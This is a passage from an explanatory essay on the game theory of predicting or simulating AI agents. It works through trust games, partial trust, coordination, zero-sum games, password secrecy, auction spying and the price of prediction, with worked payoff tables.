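Alice could also solve the problem if she could commit to rejecting any agent she finds cooperating less than 90% of the time, even though she would gain by accepting one at 89%. At c = 2, there would be an equilibrium in which Bob sends a 90% agent in 98 cases out of 100 and a thief in the other two, while Alice simulates 72% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. She would average 5.84 and he would average 28. The model rules out this commitment, along with every other threat she would not want to carry out.

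### Agents that see Alice's move before acting

The same failure occurs in many games besides the trust game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation cannot produce a strict Pareto improvement in any finite game where Alice moves first and Bob's agent sees her move before responding. This holds whether the agent responds selfishly or generously, as long as it never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

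The trust game has this form, although its table shows both players choosing at the same time. Bob's action matters only if Alice trusts him, so it makes no difference whether the agent acts before or after learning that she trusts him.

The proof starts from the amount that Alice can guarantee herself, v, which is what she gets from her safest move if the agent responds as selfishly as possible. In the trust game, v is 0, because she can walk out. The argument then has four steps:

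1. Take any agent that Bob might send, and let m be the move that Alice would make after simulating it.
2. Replace it with a harsher agent. If Alice makes any move other than m, the new agent gives the response that is best for Bob. If she makes move m, it randomises in such a way that she gets exactly v on average.
3. Move m is still a best response for Alice, because every other move now gives her v or less. Bob does at least as well as before against every move, whether or not she has simulated.
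4. In equilibrium, Bob has therefore already squeezed her down to v. If she simulates, she ends up with at most v − c. She can have v for free by making her safest move, so she never simulates.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on the condition that none of the agent's available responses is better for both players than another. A response that gives Alice less therefore gives Bob more, so he can lower her payoff without lowering his own.

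The theorem covers many ordinary deals. A borrower's agent usually knows how much money it has received before deciding whether to repay, and a seller's agent usually knows what the buyer has ordered before deciding whether to deliver. If such an agent can randomise privately, and nothing else constrains Bob or Alice, the option to buy a prediction of its probabilities will not create trust.

### Adding an option of partial trust

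The prospects are better if the agent cannot see how far Alice is trusting it. Suppose she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and more secure banks. She would earn less from an honest agent, but a thief could take less from her. Kovařík and colleagues give this version the following payoffs:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
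| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The new option changes nothing without prediction. Bob would defect at either level of trust, so Alice still walks out and both get 0.

The first step in solving the simulation game is to find Alice's best response to an agent that cooperates with probability q. On average, full trust earns her 120q − 100 and partial trust earns her 35q − 25. Full trust earns more than partial trust when 85q is above 75, so it is her best response when q is above 75/85 (88.2%). Partial trust is best when q is between 25/35 (71.4%) and 88.2%, and walking out is best when q is below 71.4%.

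Bob can choose any value of q, but only three agents matter. Within each range, Alice's response to a simulated agent stays the same, and Bob earns more by cooperating less. He therefore goes to the bottom of the range:

- The careful agent cooperates 88.2% of the time, just enough to keep Alice's full trust.
- The sloppy agent cooperates 71.4% of the time, just enough to keep her partial trust.
- The thief always defects.

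Kovařík and colleagues prove that every finite game reduces in this way to one with finitely many agents, although their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions that Bob has. In the present game, the reduction gives a table that is small enough to solve by hand. At c = 2, the average payoffs are:

| | Careful agent | Sloppy agent | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 5.9, 29.4 | −14.3, 42.9 | −100, 100 |
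| Alice trusts partially | 5.9, 11.8 | 0, 14.3 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 14.3 | −2, 0 |

The careful agent leaves Alice with 5.9 before the fee, whereas the best agent for Bob in the original trust game left her with nothing. If Bob cut the cooperation rate below 88.2%, Alice would respond with partial trust instead of walking out, and his average would drop from 29.4 to less than half of that. Bob therefore stops lowering the rate while Alice still has something left to pay for a prediction.

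Alice still has no reason to buy a simulation unless Bob occasionally sends the thief. In the new equilibrium, Bob mixes the careful agent with the thief, and Alice mixes simulation with partial trust.

Let p be the probability that Bob sends the thief. Alice earns the same from the careful agent whether she simulates it or trusts it partially, apart from the fee. With the thief, simulating saves her the 25 that she would lose under partial trust. She is indifferent when

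25p = c, which gives p = c/25, or 8% at c = 2.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. The careful agent earns Bob 29.4 if she does and 11.8 if she does not. The thief earns him nothing if she simulates and 25 if she does not. He is indifferent when

29.4s + 11.8(1 − s) = 25(1 − s), which gives s = 9/29, or about 31%.

Four things can then happen. The payoffs in each row are averages over the agent's own randomness:

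| Event | Probability | Alice, Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial trust, careful agent | 63.4% | 5.9, 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Partial trust, thief | 5.5% | −25, 25 | 0 |
| Simulation, careful agent | 28.6% | 3.9, 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Simulation, thief | 2.5% | −2, 0 | −2 |

Alice averages about 3.41 and Bob about 17.24, compared with 0 each without prediction.

Neither player would do better by changing strategy. The two agents together cooperate about 81% of the time, so Alice would lose 2.6 on average if she trusted fully without simulating. If she walked out, she would get 0. Both are worse than 3.41. If Bob sent the sloppy agent, Alice would trust it partially whether or not she simulated it, and he would average 14.3, which is less than 17.24. An agent more honest than the careful one would gain no extra trust and steal less often. One that cooperates at a rate between those of the sloppy and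 careful agents would get the same partial trust as the sloppy agent and exploit it less. If an agent cooperated less than the sloppy one but more than the thief, Alice would reject it after simulation, as she does the thief, and it would earn less than the thief when she trusts it blindly.

Alice's average payoff is (100 − 21c)/17, where c is the cost of simulation. This is positive when c is below 100/21, or about 4.76. Above that, she prefers to walk out, and this equilibrium disappears. With exact prediction in the original trust game, she could profitably pay up to 16.7. Bob's average payoff stays at 17.24 at any cost below 4.76, because how often Alice simulates depends only on his payoffs.

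Both players still do worse than they would with exact prediction. If Alice could learn the agent's actual choice at c = 2, the equilibrium of the original trust game would still be an equilibrium with partial trust added. The players would average 17.6 and 20, for a total of 37.6, compared with 20.7 here. Fees account for little of the difference, since Alice spends only 0.62 on average. Most of it is because she uses the less profitable arrangement more than two thirds of the time, and because even the careful agent steals about one time in eight.

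The equilibrium is partly self-correcting. If the share of thieves rose above 8%, Alice would simulate more often, and thieves would then earn less than careful agents. If the share fell below 8%, she would simulate less often and theft would become more profitable.

All of this requires Alice to be able to hide her choice between full and partial trust from the agent. If the agent could see her choice, the theorem on informed agents would apply. Bob would send an agent that always steals under partial trust and cooperates 5/6 of the time under full trust. Partial trust would be useless to Alice, full trust would earn her nothing on average, and she would again have no reason to pay for a prediction.

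### How good the safer option has to be

Kovařík and colleagues extend the example to games with any number of levels of trust. Bob's agent can cooperate or defect, and Alice can walk out, which gives both players 0. At every level of trust, Alice gains if the agent cooperates and loses if it defects, while Bob gains either way but gains more if it defects. A higher level of trust increases all of these gains and losses. Some further technical conditions rule out ties.

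In such a game, mixed-strategy simulation that is cheap enough adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the base game, if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Full trust lets her gain 20 at the risk of losing 100, a ratio of 0.2. Secure banking lets her gain 10 at the risk of losing 25, a ratio of 0.4, so it meets the condition.

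Simply halving the loan would not work, because Alice would then gain 10 or lose 50, the same ratio as before. Both the full loan and the half loan would become unprofitable at the same cooperation rate, 83.3%, and Bob could lower his agent's cooperation rate all the way to that level. The lower level of trust is useful only if it protects Alice, for example through better security, insurance or collateral.

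The second condition is that Bob must value full trust highly enough. For each lower level of trust T, let q(T) be the lowest cooperation rate at which T is still a best response for Alice, and let B(T) be what Bob earns on average from an agent that cooperates at that rate when she plays T. Let q(F) and B(F) be the same quantities for full trust. Leaving out any level of trust that is never uniquely best for Alice, the proof requires that for every T,

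q(T) / q(F) > B(T) / B(F).

In the example, the left side is 71.4/88.2, or 0.81, and the right side is 14.3/29.4, or 0.49, so the condition holds. It always holds if Bob's payoff from cooperating under full trust is high enough, because increasing that payoff raises B(F) and leaves the other three quantities unchanged.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose Alice's payoffs stay the same, but full trust earns Bob only 14 if his agent cooperates and 30 if it defects. The careful agent now earns him 15.9 when Alice trusts it fully, which is still more than the 14.3 he gets from the sloppy agent. So if Alice could see his agent's probabilities for free, he would send the careful one and both would gain.

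But Alice has to pay to simulate, and she has to do it often enough to deter theft. She would have to simulate with probability 5/11 to make Bob indifferent between the careful agent and the thief, and he would then average 13.6 from either. The sloppy agent earns him 14.3 whether she simulates or not, so he switches to it. The sloppy agent leaves Alice with nothing, so she stops simulating, and both players are back to 0. For the equilibrium to hold, the careful agent has to earn Bob more than about 17.6 under full trust, if Alice's payoffs and the payoffs of partial trust stay the same.

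An analyst therefore has to check that visible commitment would help both sides and that Bob would rather earn full trust some of the time than partial trust all of the time.

### Choosing where to meet

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help players who need to coordinate. In a pure coordination game, each player chooses one of several meeting points. Both gain if they choose the same one and get 0 otherwise.

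Bob does not benefit from private randomness in such a game. If his agent picked its meeting point at random, it would sometimes miss Alice even after she had simulated it, so he does better by choosing at random among agents that each go to a fixed place. Predicting the agent's probabilities is then as good as predicting its action.

In the earlier café example, Alice gets 20 from meeting at either café, while Bob gets 10 from meeting at the first and 20 at the second. Without prediction, they can settle on either café, but they can also end up in an equilibrium where both choose at random and often miss each other. Alice then averages 10 and Bob 6.7. The equilibrium with prediction is better for both than this random one. At c = 2, Bob goes to the second café 10% of the time, Alice averages 18, and Bob averages 10.

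Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If simulation is cheap enough, there are equilibria that involve it, and both players do better in them than by choosing at random among all the meeting points. But Alice always gets less than she would at her favourite meeting point, and Bob never gets more than he would at his. Simulation can help players who would otherwise miss each other, but, as with exact prediction, they could do as well by settling on a good meeting point.

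### Choosing where to meet when trust is also a problem

If the players also have to trust each other once they meet, settling on a meeting point is no longer enough. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob's agent each go to one of two places or stay at home. If they meet, they play a trust game with these payoffs:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
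| First place, Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| First place, Alice walks out | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |
| Second place, Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| Second place, Alice walks out | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |

A player who stays at home gets 1. A player who goes out and misses the other gets 0.

Without prediction, Bob's agent would defect at either place, so Alice would walk out and Bob would lose 99. Bob therefore prefers to keep his agent at home. Alice then has nobody to meet, so she stays at home too, and each gets 1.

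With prediction, Bob lowers his agent's cooperation rate, as he did in the original trust game, until Alice is indifferent between trusting it and walking out. That rate is 108/119 (90.8%) at the first place and 109/119 (91.6%) at the second. Alice therefore gets 9 at the first place and 10 at the second, while Bob gets 21.85 and 21.68 respectively. Alice prefers the second place because walking out is worth more to her there, while Bob prefers the first because walking out is worth less to her, so his agent can steal slightly more.

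Because their tastes differ, there can be an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends his agent to Alice's favourite place and sometimes to his own. Alice either simulates the agent to find out where it is going or goes straight to her favourite place and trusts it there.

If Bob chooses his own favourite with probability p, simulating gains Alice 9p, because she would otherwise miss him. She is indifferent when 9p = c, so p is 2/9, or about 22%, at c = 2. Bob earns 21.68 for certain by going to Alice's favourite place, or 21.85 by going to his own if she simulates and 0 if she does not. He is indifferent when she simulates with probability 129/130. (The paper's proof has 129/259, which would not make him indifferent, but its conclusion holds with the corrected figure.)

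Alice averages 7.8 and Bob averages 21.7, compared with 1 each if they stay at home. Bob would gain nothing by sending a thief to Alice's favourite place, because she would almost certainly detect it and walk out, and he would lose 99. The equilibrium lasts until c reaches about 4.7, when Alice would do equally well by going straight to Bob's favourite place.

As in the original trust game, once Alice and Bob have met, she gains nothing by trusting him rather than walking out. She is still willing to pay for a prediction because she can use it to learn where the agent will be, and both options are much better for her than missing him.

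The general theorem covers games with any number of meeting points, each with its own trust game. Cheap mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if two conditions hold. First, the players must not share a favourite meeting point when each ranks the points by what they would get there if Bob committed to his best probabilities. If they did, Bob would have no reason to go anywhere else, and Alice could find him without paying. Second, Bob must lose enough when Alice walks out that he would not risk sending a thief.

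Suppose walking out is worth 10 to Alice at both places, so that neither player has a favourite. Bob can still keep Alice from predicting his choice by tossing a coin, as he could with the two payment platforms. At c = 2, Alice always simulates and averages 8, and Bob earns 21.7.

When Alice and Bob have different favourite places, the equilibrium is fragile. If Bob went to his own favourite a little too often, Alice would always simulate. He would then always go there, so she could follow him without simulating. But once she stopped simulating, he could steal, so she would no longer trust him and both would end up at home again. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the equilibrium with partial trust does not have this weakness.

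## Checking who could lose from prediction

In the trust game, prediction doesn't always help, but it never hurts anyone. In other games it can leave Alice, Bob or both worse off, or shift the loss onto a third party who isn't in the payoff table. Unless stated otherwise, the predictions below reveal the agent's exact action.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to zero. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an unfair guessing game in which Bob's agent and Alice each pick a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, Bob pays Alice 1. Otherwise, she pays him 1.

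Suppose N is 10. Without prediction, both pick at random, so Alice wins one round in ten. She averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and Bob averages 0.8. If she can predict the agent's number, she wins every round and averages 1 − c, which is 0.5 when c = 0.5, while Bob averages −1. She buys the prediction every time if it costs less than 1.8.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, prediction never leaves Alice worse off or Bob better off, whatever it costs. Let v be the average payoff that Alice can guarantee herself in the base game. She can still guarantee v by ignoring the option to predict, so she gets at least v in every equilibrium. Bob loses what she wins before fees, which is also at least v. The sum of the payoffs can't rise either, because it is zero without prediction and zero minus the fees with it.

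As in rock-paper-scissors, Bob is safe if Alice can learn only the probabilities. In every finite zero-sum game, he has a random strategy that holds her average payoff to v even if she knows the probabilities, so she has no reason to pay to predict him. If Bob cannot randomise privately, he should keep his agent's code secret. Kovařík and colleagues expect a player like Bob to withhold details and perhaps deliberately make the design hard to analyse.

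### How the option to look can hurt Alice

Alice herself can lose from being able to predict. Kovařík and colleagues show this with payoffs they call the commitment game. As an invented illustration of these payoffs, suppose Bob's agent provides either a basic or a premium service, and Alice signs either a basic or a premium contract. The premium service does not run on a basic contract.

| | Basic agent | Premium agent |
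|---|---|---|
| Alice signs the premium contract | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice signs the basic contract | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, Bob does better with the basic agent under either contract. Alice knows this, so in the only equilibrium she signs the basic contract and gets 2, while Bob gets 1.

Now suppose Alice can look at the agent for free before signing, and Bob expects her to. If he sends the basic agent, she signs the basic contract and he gets 1. If he sends the premium agent, she sees that a basic contract would be useless, signs the premium one, and he gets 2. So he sends the premium agent. Alice's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and Bob's rises from 1 to 2.

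Alice can choose not to look at the agent's code, but that doesn't prevent her loss. Bob chooses his agent first and never finds out whether she looked. Once he has sent the premium agent, she gets 1 if she looks and 0 if she signs the basic contract without looking. To get her 2 back, she would have to convince him before he chooses that she won't look. He has no reason to believe her, because a free look cannot hurt her once he has chosen. She would need a barrier Bob can see, such as a platform rule that keeps the code from her.

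The old equilibrium still exists when looking is free, but it is not trembling-hand perfect, which means it does not survive small mistakes. If there is even a tiny chance that Bob sends the premium agent by mistake, Alice does better by looking than by signing the basic contract blindly. Once she always looks, Bob sends the premium agent on purpose. If someone paid Alice to look, the old equilibrium would no longer exist.

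A small fee does not solve the problem. At c = 0.2, the game has three equilibria:

| What Alice does | What Bob sends | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Always signs the basic contract blindly | Always the basic agent | 2, 1 |
| Looks half the time, otherwise signs the basic contract | The premium agent 20% of the time | 1.6, 1 |
| Looks half the time, otherwise signs the premium contract | The premium agent 90% of the time | 0.9, 2 |

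Alice is worse off in both equilibria where she looks than she was before she had the option to look. Those equilibria disappear only when c is above 2/3.

As in the trust game, Alice makes Bob a Stackelberg leader by predicting him, and he picks the commitment that suits him best. In the trust game, that commitment also suits her. An analyst can check whether prediction could hurt Alice by finding Bob's best visible commitment and comparing what she gets from it with what she gets now.

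### When prediction exposes a secret

Both players can lose if prediction reveals something Bob needs to hide. In another example from the 2023 paper, Alice proposes a joint start-up to Bob. If he accepts, each earns 100, and he puts his profit in an account with a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

| After Bob joins | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|
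| Alice leaves the account alone | 100, 100 |
| Alice guesses correctly | 200, −10 |
| Alice guesses wrongly and goes to jail | −999, 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a blind guess would almost certainly send Alice to jail. She leaves the account alone, Bob joins, and both get 100.

If Bob acts through an agent, an exact prediction covers everything the agent will do, including the password it will choose. Alice can then steal the money and end up with 200 − c, where c is what the prediction costs. This is more than 100 if c is less than 100. Bob would lose 10 by joining, so he would rather refuse.

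Suppose both get 0 if Bob refuses. He can't refuse every time in equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for predictions and he could safely join. At c = 2, he joins 2% of the time and she predicts 10 times out of 11. She averages 2 and he averages 0, compared with 100 each if she could not predict. The project goes ahead less often as prediction gets cheaper.

The remedy is to let Alice learn only the probabilities. She then learns that every password is equally likely, which does not help her steal anything, so Bob can safely join. But the agent has to choose its password after she tests it, using random numbers she cannot copy, because she would find any password that Bob wrote into the code.

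The password stands for anything valuable to Bob only while it stays secret. Kovařík and colleagues point out that opening an agent to prediction may conflict with protecting privacy and trade secrets. Randomising works for passwords because any random password is as good as another. It would not protect a customer list or the lowest price Bob would accept, because he can't replace these with random ones without loss. To protect them, he has to limit which parts of the agent Alice can examine.

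A more revealing prediction is not always better. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, cheap mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game, while pure-strategy simulation does not. Their proof modifies the partial-trust game, in which Alice can choose a safer but less profitable arrangement, in two ways.

First, either player can refuse to take part, which gives both −200. Second, after the game, Bob protects his winnings with one of three passwords. Let x be the amount by which his payoff exceeds −200. If Alice guesses the password, she takes x + 1 from him. If she guesses wrongly, she pays a penalty of 2(x + 1). By guessing blindly, she would gain on average

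(x + 1)/3 − (2/3) · 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1),

so she does not try. The results for a simulation cost below 0.1 are:

| What Alice can predict | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At best 0, 0 |
| The exact action and password | Both far below 0 |
| Only the probabilities | About 5.8, 17.2 |

With exact prediction, Alice would take so much that Bob ended up with −201. He would get −200 by refusing, so he refuses at least 90% of the time. If she can predict only the probabilities, his password is safe and the equilibrium of the partial-trust game is still an equilibrium. The large penalty for refusing makes this game artificial, but a real deal could also involve trust that depends on being predictable and profits that depend on a secret.

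### Which equilibrium the players end up in

Prediction can make a better equilibrium possible without ensuring that the players reach it. In the trust game, Alice walking out is still an equilibrium, so both players can still end up with 0.

Kovařík and colleagues show that an old equilibrium survives the introduction of exact prediction if and only if the simulation cost is at least as high as the value of information in that equilibrium. When Alice can learn only probabilities, all the old equilibria survive. Kovařík and colleagues add that simulation can create new equilibria that are worse than some or even all of the old ones. They leave open which equilibrium the players would choose.

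Cheap prediction does make it easier to escape mutual distrust. Without it, Alice would start trusting only if she believed more than 83.3% of agents were honest. If she can pay c = 2 to check an agent, checking earns her 20q − 2 on average, where q is the share of honest agents. This is better than walking out when q is above 10%. At c = 0.2, the threshold falls to 1%. A few honest agents could therefore get her to start checking, which would give Bob a reason to send honest agents.

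In games with several plausible equilibria, whether Alice gains or loses from prediction depends on what would have happened without it. The standard example is Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose meeting at the theatre is worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob, meeting at the stadium is worth 10 to Alice and 20 to Bob, and missing each other is worth 0 to both.

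Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens in such games if someone subsidises prediction so heavily that Alice always looks. Bob then sends his agent to the stadium, and she follows. Leaving out the subsidy, the effects are:

| What they would have done without prediction | Alice, Bob before | Alice, Bob after |
|---|---|---|
| Met at the theatre | 20, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Met at the stadium | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
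| Chosen at random, often missing each other | 6.7, 6.7 | 10, 20 |

Alice loses 10 in the first case, is unaffected in the second, and gains 3.3 in the third. An analyst needs to know how people currently behave, as well as the payoff table, to tell which of these effects to expect.

The 2023 paper treats Chicken in the same way, and describes the random equilibrium in such games as worse for both players than either of the other two equilibria. That doesn't quite fit Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that both get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash, and otherwise the one who goes straight gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −10. In the random equilibrium, each goes straight 10% of the time and averages −1, which is better than the −10 a player gets in the equilibrium where only that player swerves.

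If Alice always predicts what Bob's agent will do, Bob sends one that goes straight, and she has to swerve. Apart from the subsidy, she never gains from this and may lose a lot. Being able to predict an agent is a handicap in deals where the danger is that one side will bully the other.

Stag Hunt is more encouraging. Two hunters get 20 each if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 10 whatever the other does. They can get stuck in an equilibrium where both hunt hares, because neither wants to risk hunting the stag alone. Subsidised prediction removes this equilibrium, because if Alice always looks at Bob's agent, he can safely send one that hunts the stag, and she will see this and join it. If she has to pay even a small fee to look, the equilibrium survives, because she has no reason to look at an agent she already expects to hunt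 hares.

### People outside the game

All the comparisons so far cover only Alice and Bob. Prediction can make both of them better off and someone else worse off, as research on spying in auctions shows.

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. *Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2021) analyses such an auction with two bidders, one of whom has a spy who reports the other's bid. The item is worth v to each bidder with probability θ and nothing otherwise. With probability μ, the spy is a double agent, and the spied-on bidder decides what the spy reports.

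If v is 100, θ is 1/2 and μ is 1/5, their formulas give the following average payoffs:

| | Spied-on bidder | Spying bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spy | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Honest spy | 25 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Possible double agent | 29 | 45 | 1 | 75 |

With an honest spy, the spied-on bidder knows that a rival who wants the item will match any bid, and the model's rules then give the item to the rival. The spied-on bidder can win only if the rival does not want the item, and in that case a bid of zero is enough. The rival also bids zero, so the seller earns nothing.

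If the spy may be a double agent, the spy always reports a bid of zero in the equilibrium shown in the table. A bidder who controls the spy can secretly bid more and win. The spying bidder cannot tell whether the report is true, and so sometimes bids above zero as a precaution. These bids never exceed 10, whereas bids go up to 50 when there is no spy. For any μ between 0 and 1, the average payoffs are

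Spied-on bidder: θv(1 − θ + θμ(1 − μ))

Spying bidder: θv(1 − θμ)

Seller: θ²μ²v

The spied-on bidder gains from the spying if there is any chance that the spy is a double agent. Both bidders then want the spying to continue, so they are in effect colluding without an agreement. Most of the harm to the seller comes from the spying itself, since even an honest spy reduces the seller's revenue to zero. The possibility of a double agent gives the spied-on bidder a reason not to complain. Fan and colleagues also find other equilibria in which the seller earns somewhat more, but still less than without a spy.

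Social welfare, counting the seller, stays at 75 because the item always goes to someone who wants it, if anyone does. An analyst who counted only the bidders would conclude that welfare rose from 50 to 74, but that gain is money the seller loses.

*Spying and imperfect commitment in first-price auctions* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2023) describes the same problem as one where any information system, not just a human spy, leaks a bid that the bidder can sometimes secretly revise. An AI bidding agent would fit this description if a rival could test it and its owner could sometimes replace it afterwards.

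Bids sometimes leak in practice. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 4.3 million Russian procurement auctions from 2011 to 2016, in which researchers suspected leaks in at least 10% of the auctions, and a later study that estimated the share at around 9%. *Auctions with leaks about early bids* (2020) reports laboratory experiments in which the second bidder learned the first one's bid with a known probability. The results for first-price auctions broadly matched the theory.

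A seller could switch to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders then do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so learning a rival's bid gives them no advantage. But Fan and colleagues warn that bidders can collude in these auctions too.

Customers can lose when firms predict each other's prices. *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2019) studies two firms that sell similar products. If one firm can see the other's price before setting its own, the firm that goes first has a reason to charge more, because it knows its rival will respond by charging more too.

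For example, suppose neither firm has costs and each sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Without spying, both charge 0.667. With spying, the first firm charges 0.714 and the second 0.679. Their profits rise by 0.4% and 3.6%, and customers pay more for both products.

This result doesn't hold if the spy's information is even slightly inaccurate, because the second firm can already work out what the first will charge and ignores the report. Fan and colleagues show that spying becomes useful again if each firm's costs are private. A firm with low costs may then lose from being spied on, because its low price prompts its rival to charge less. It can't avoid this loss by waiting until its rival has set a price, because the rival would take the delay as a sign that its costs are low.

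An analyst should therefore add a column to the payoff table for each party the deal affects, including those with no decision to make. This matters even more when both players welcome prediction, because their agreement may be a sign of collusion, as it can be when agents read each other's code.

### Why no quick test covers every game

There is probably no fast way to check, for any payoff table, whether exact prediction adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this question is co-NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every game would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

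The proof uses the known result that it is hard to determine whether a given game has an equilibrium in which Alice gets more than some amount x. Kovařík and colleagues build a larger game in which the players first vote on whether to play the given one. They set the payoffs so that, without prediction, both vote to play it. With prediction, Bob votes against, and Alice sees this and does the same. She then gets exactly x, and he gets more than he could in the given game. If prediction costs money, a side game of rock-paper-scissors gives Alice a reason to predict Bob every time. Prediction therefore helps only if the given game has no equilibrium that gives Alice more than x, so a fast test for whether prediction helps would also determine whether such an equilibrium exists.

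Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for predictions that reveal only probabilities. It is NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium better than all the old ones, so again there is no fast general method unless every problem in NP has one. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, for Alice, for Bob, for the player who does worse, or for a total such as the sum of their payoffs.

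In the proof, it is easy to see that prediction adds an equilibrium in which Alice gets 1 − c and Bob gets 1. It is hard to tell whether the players could already have got 1 each in the original game, without prediction.

A designer who has one small game to assess can still solve it with and without prediction, because these theorems concern how quickly the work can grow as games get larger. One simple way to find equilibria is to check every pair made up of a set of actions that Alice might mix and a set that Bob might mix. If each player has three actions, there are 49 pairs. With ten actions each, there are about a million, which a computer can handle.

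With 30 actions each, however, there are more than a billion billion pairs of action subsets, so a designer writing a rule for thousands of different kinds of deals cannot count on solving every game. Even the fast method for typical games with cheap exact prediction finds only the equilibria with prediction. To compare these with the equilibria without prediction, the designer still has to find every equilibrium of the original game, including any in which the players randomise.

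Such a designer would do better to sort deals into families whose results are already known. A lending platform, for example, could allow exact prediction for every loan that has the structure of the trust game, as long as the test does not expose passwords or other secrets. It could forbid prediction in its auctions, where the sellers would lose from it. It could keep prediction switched off for deals that fit no known family until someone has solved a simplified version of the game.

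## Setting the price of prediction

So far, neither player has had control over the simulation cost c, but other people can often change it. A marketplace operator could build a shared sandbox that makes testing cheaper, charge for access to agents' code, or pay part of the bill for each test. Unless stated otherwise, a prediction still reveals the agent's exact action.

### What a lower price changes

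The trust game has an equilibrium with prediction at every price from 0 to about 16.7. The table shows how this equilibrium changes within that range and what happens at prices outside it.

| Price c | Alice simulates | Bob's agent defects | Alice, Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Always | Never | 21, 20 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.5% | 19.4, 20 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 2% | 17.6, 20 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 14, 20 | 34 |
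| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8, 20 | 28 |
| 15 | 80% | 15% | 2, 20 | 22 |
| Above 16.7 | Never | At least 16.7% | 0, 0 | 0 |

A negative price means that someone pays Alice more than the prediction costs her. She then simulates Bob no matter what she expects him to do, and he becomes a Stackelberg leader who can commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this happens in every game. They also prove that the game is played as it would be without prediction once the price exceeds the difference between Alice's highest possible payoff and the payoff she can guarantee herself. In the trust game that difference is 20, although she already stops buying predictions at 16.7.

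A lower price makes Bob's agent more honest, because less theft is then enough to make a check worth buying. Alice still checks at the same rate, because that rate has to keep Bob indifferent between honesty and theft, and the fee doesn't affect his payoffs. She would check more often only if Bob's payoffs changed. For example, if theft earned him 200 instead of 100, she would have to check nine times in ten.

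Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite number of breakpoints, prices at which the pattern of equilibria changes abruptly. Between neighbouring breakpoints, any equilibrium can adjust to the price with the simulator's strategy unchanged and the simulated player's probabilities changing linearly. The trust game has only two breakpoints, at 0 and 16.7. But the number of breakpoints can double with each action added, so large games can have very many. An operator would do better to solve such a game only at the few prices it could charge.

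Old equilibria return gradually as the price rises, because each one requires a price at least as high as the value of information in it. At price c, Alice can walk out in equilibrium only if Bob's agent cooperates with probability at most c/20. When prediction is free, this means the agent must always steal. The limit rises to 10% at c = 2 and 50% at c = 10. In the café game, where Alice gets 20 at either café, the equilibrium in which both players choose at random returns when the price reaches 10.

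### A game that needs a price in between

In the trust game, both players can do well when prediction is nearly free. Kovařík and colleagues also combine two situations from their earlier examples into a game where free prediction is as bad as no prediction. Bob's agent can invite Alice into the joint start-up, where an exact prediction would let her steal his password. It can instead make her play the unfair guessing game for a stake of 150, with so many possible numbers that a blind guess almost always fails. Either player can also refuse to take part.

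| | Agent picks start-up | Agent picks guessing game | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 100, 100 | −150, 150 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 200 − c, −10 | 150 − c, −150 | −c, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't predict Bob, he would choose the guessing game, so she walks out. If she can predict him for free, she would beat him at guessing and rob him in the start-up, so he refuses.

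Suppose instead that a prediction costs a little more than 100. Alice could gain only 100 by stealing the password, so theft alone no longer justifies the fee. The danger of the guessing game still does, because a prediction there turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150. If the agent picks the guessing game with probability d and the start-up otherwise, Alice is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when

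100(1 − d) + 300d = c, which gives d = (c − 100)/200.

At c = 101, this is 0.5%. Bob is indifferent between the two projects when Alice simulates with probability s, where

100(1 − s) − 10s = 150(1 − s) − 150s, which gives s = 5/19, or about 26%.

(The paper prints 1/400 for d, which doesn't follow from its payoffs. It also gives s as 1/4 and Bob's payoff as 75, which would be right if he lost nothing when robbed.)

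At other prices, the best equilibria are as follows:

| Price c | What Bob's agent does | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | 0, 0 |
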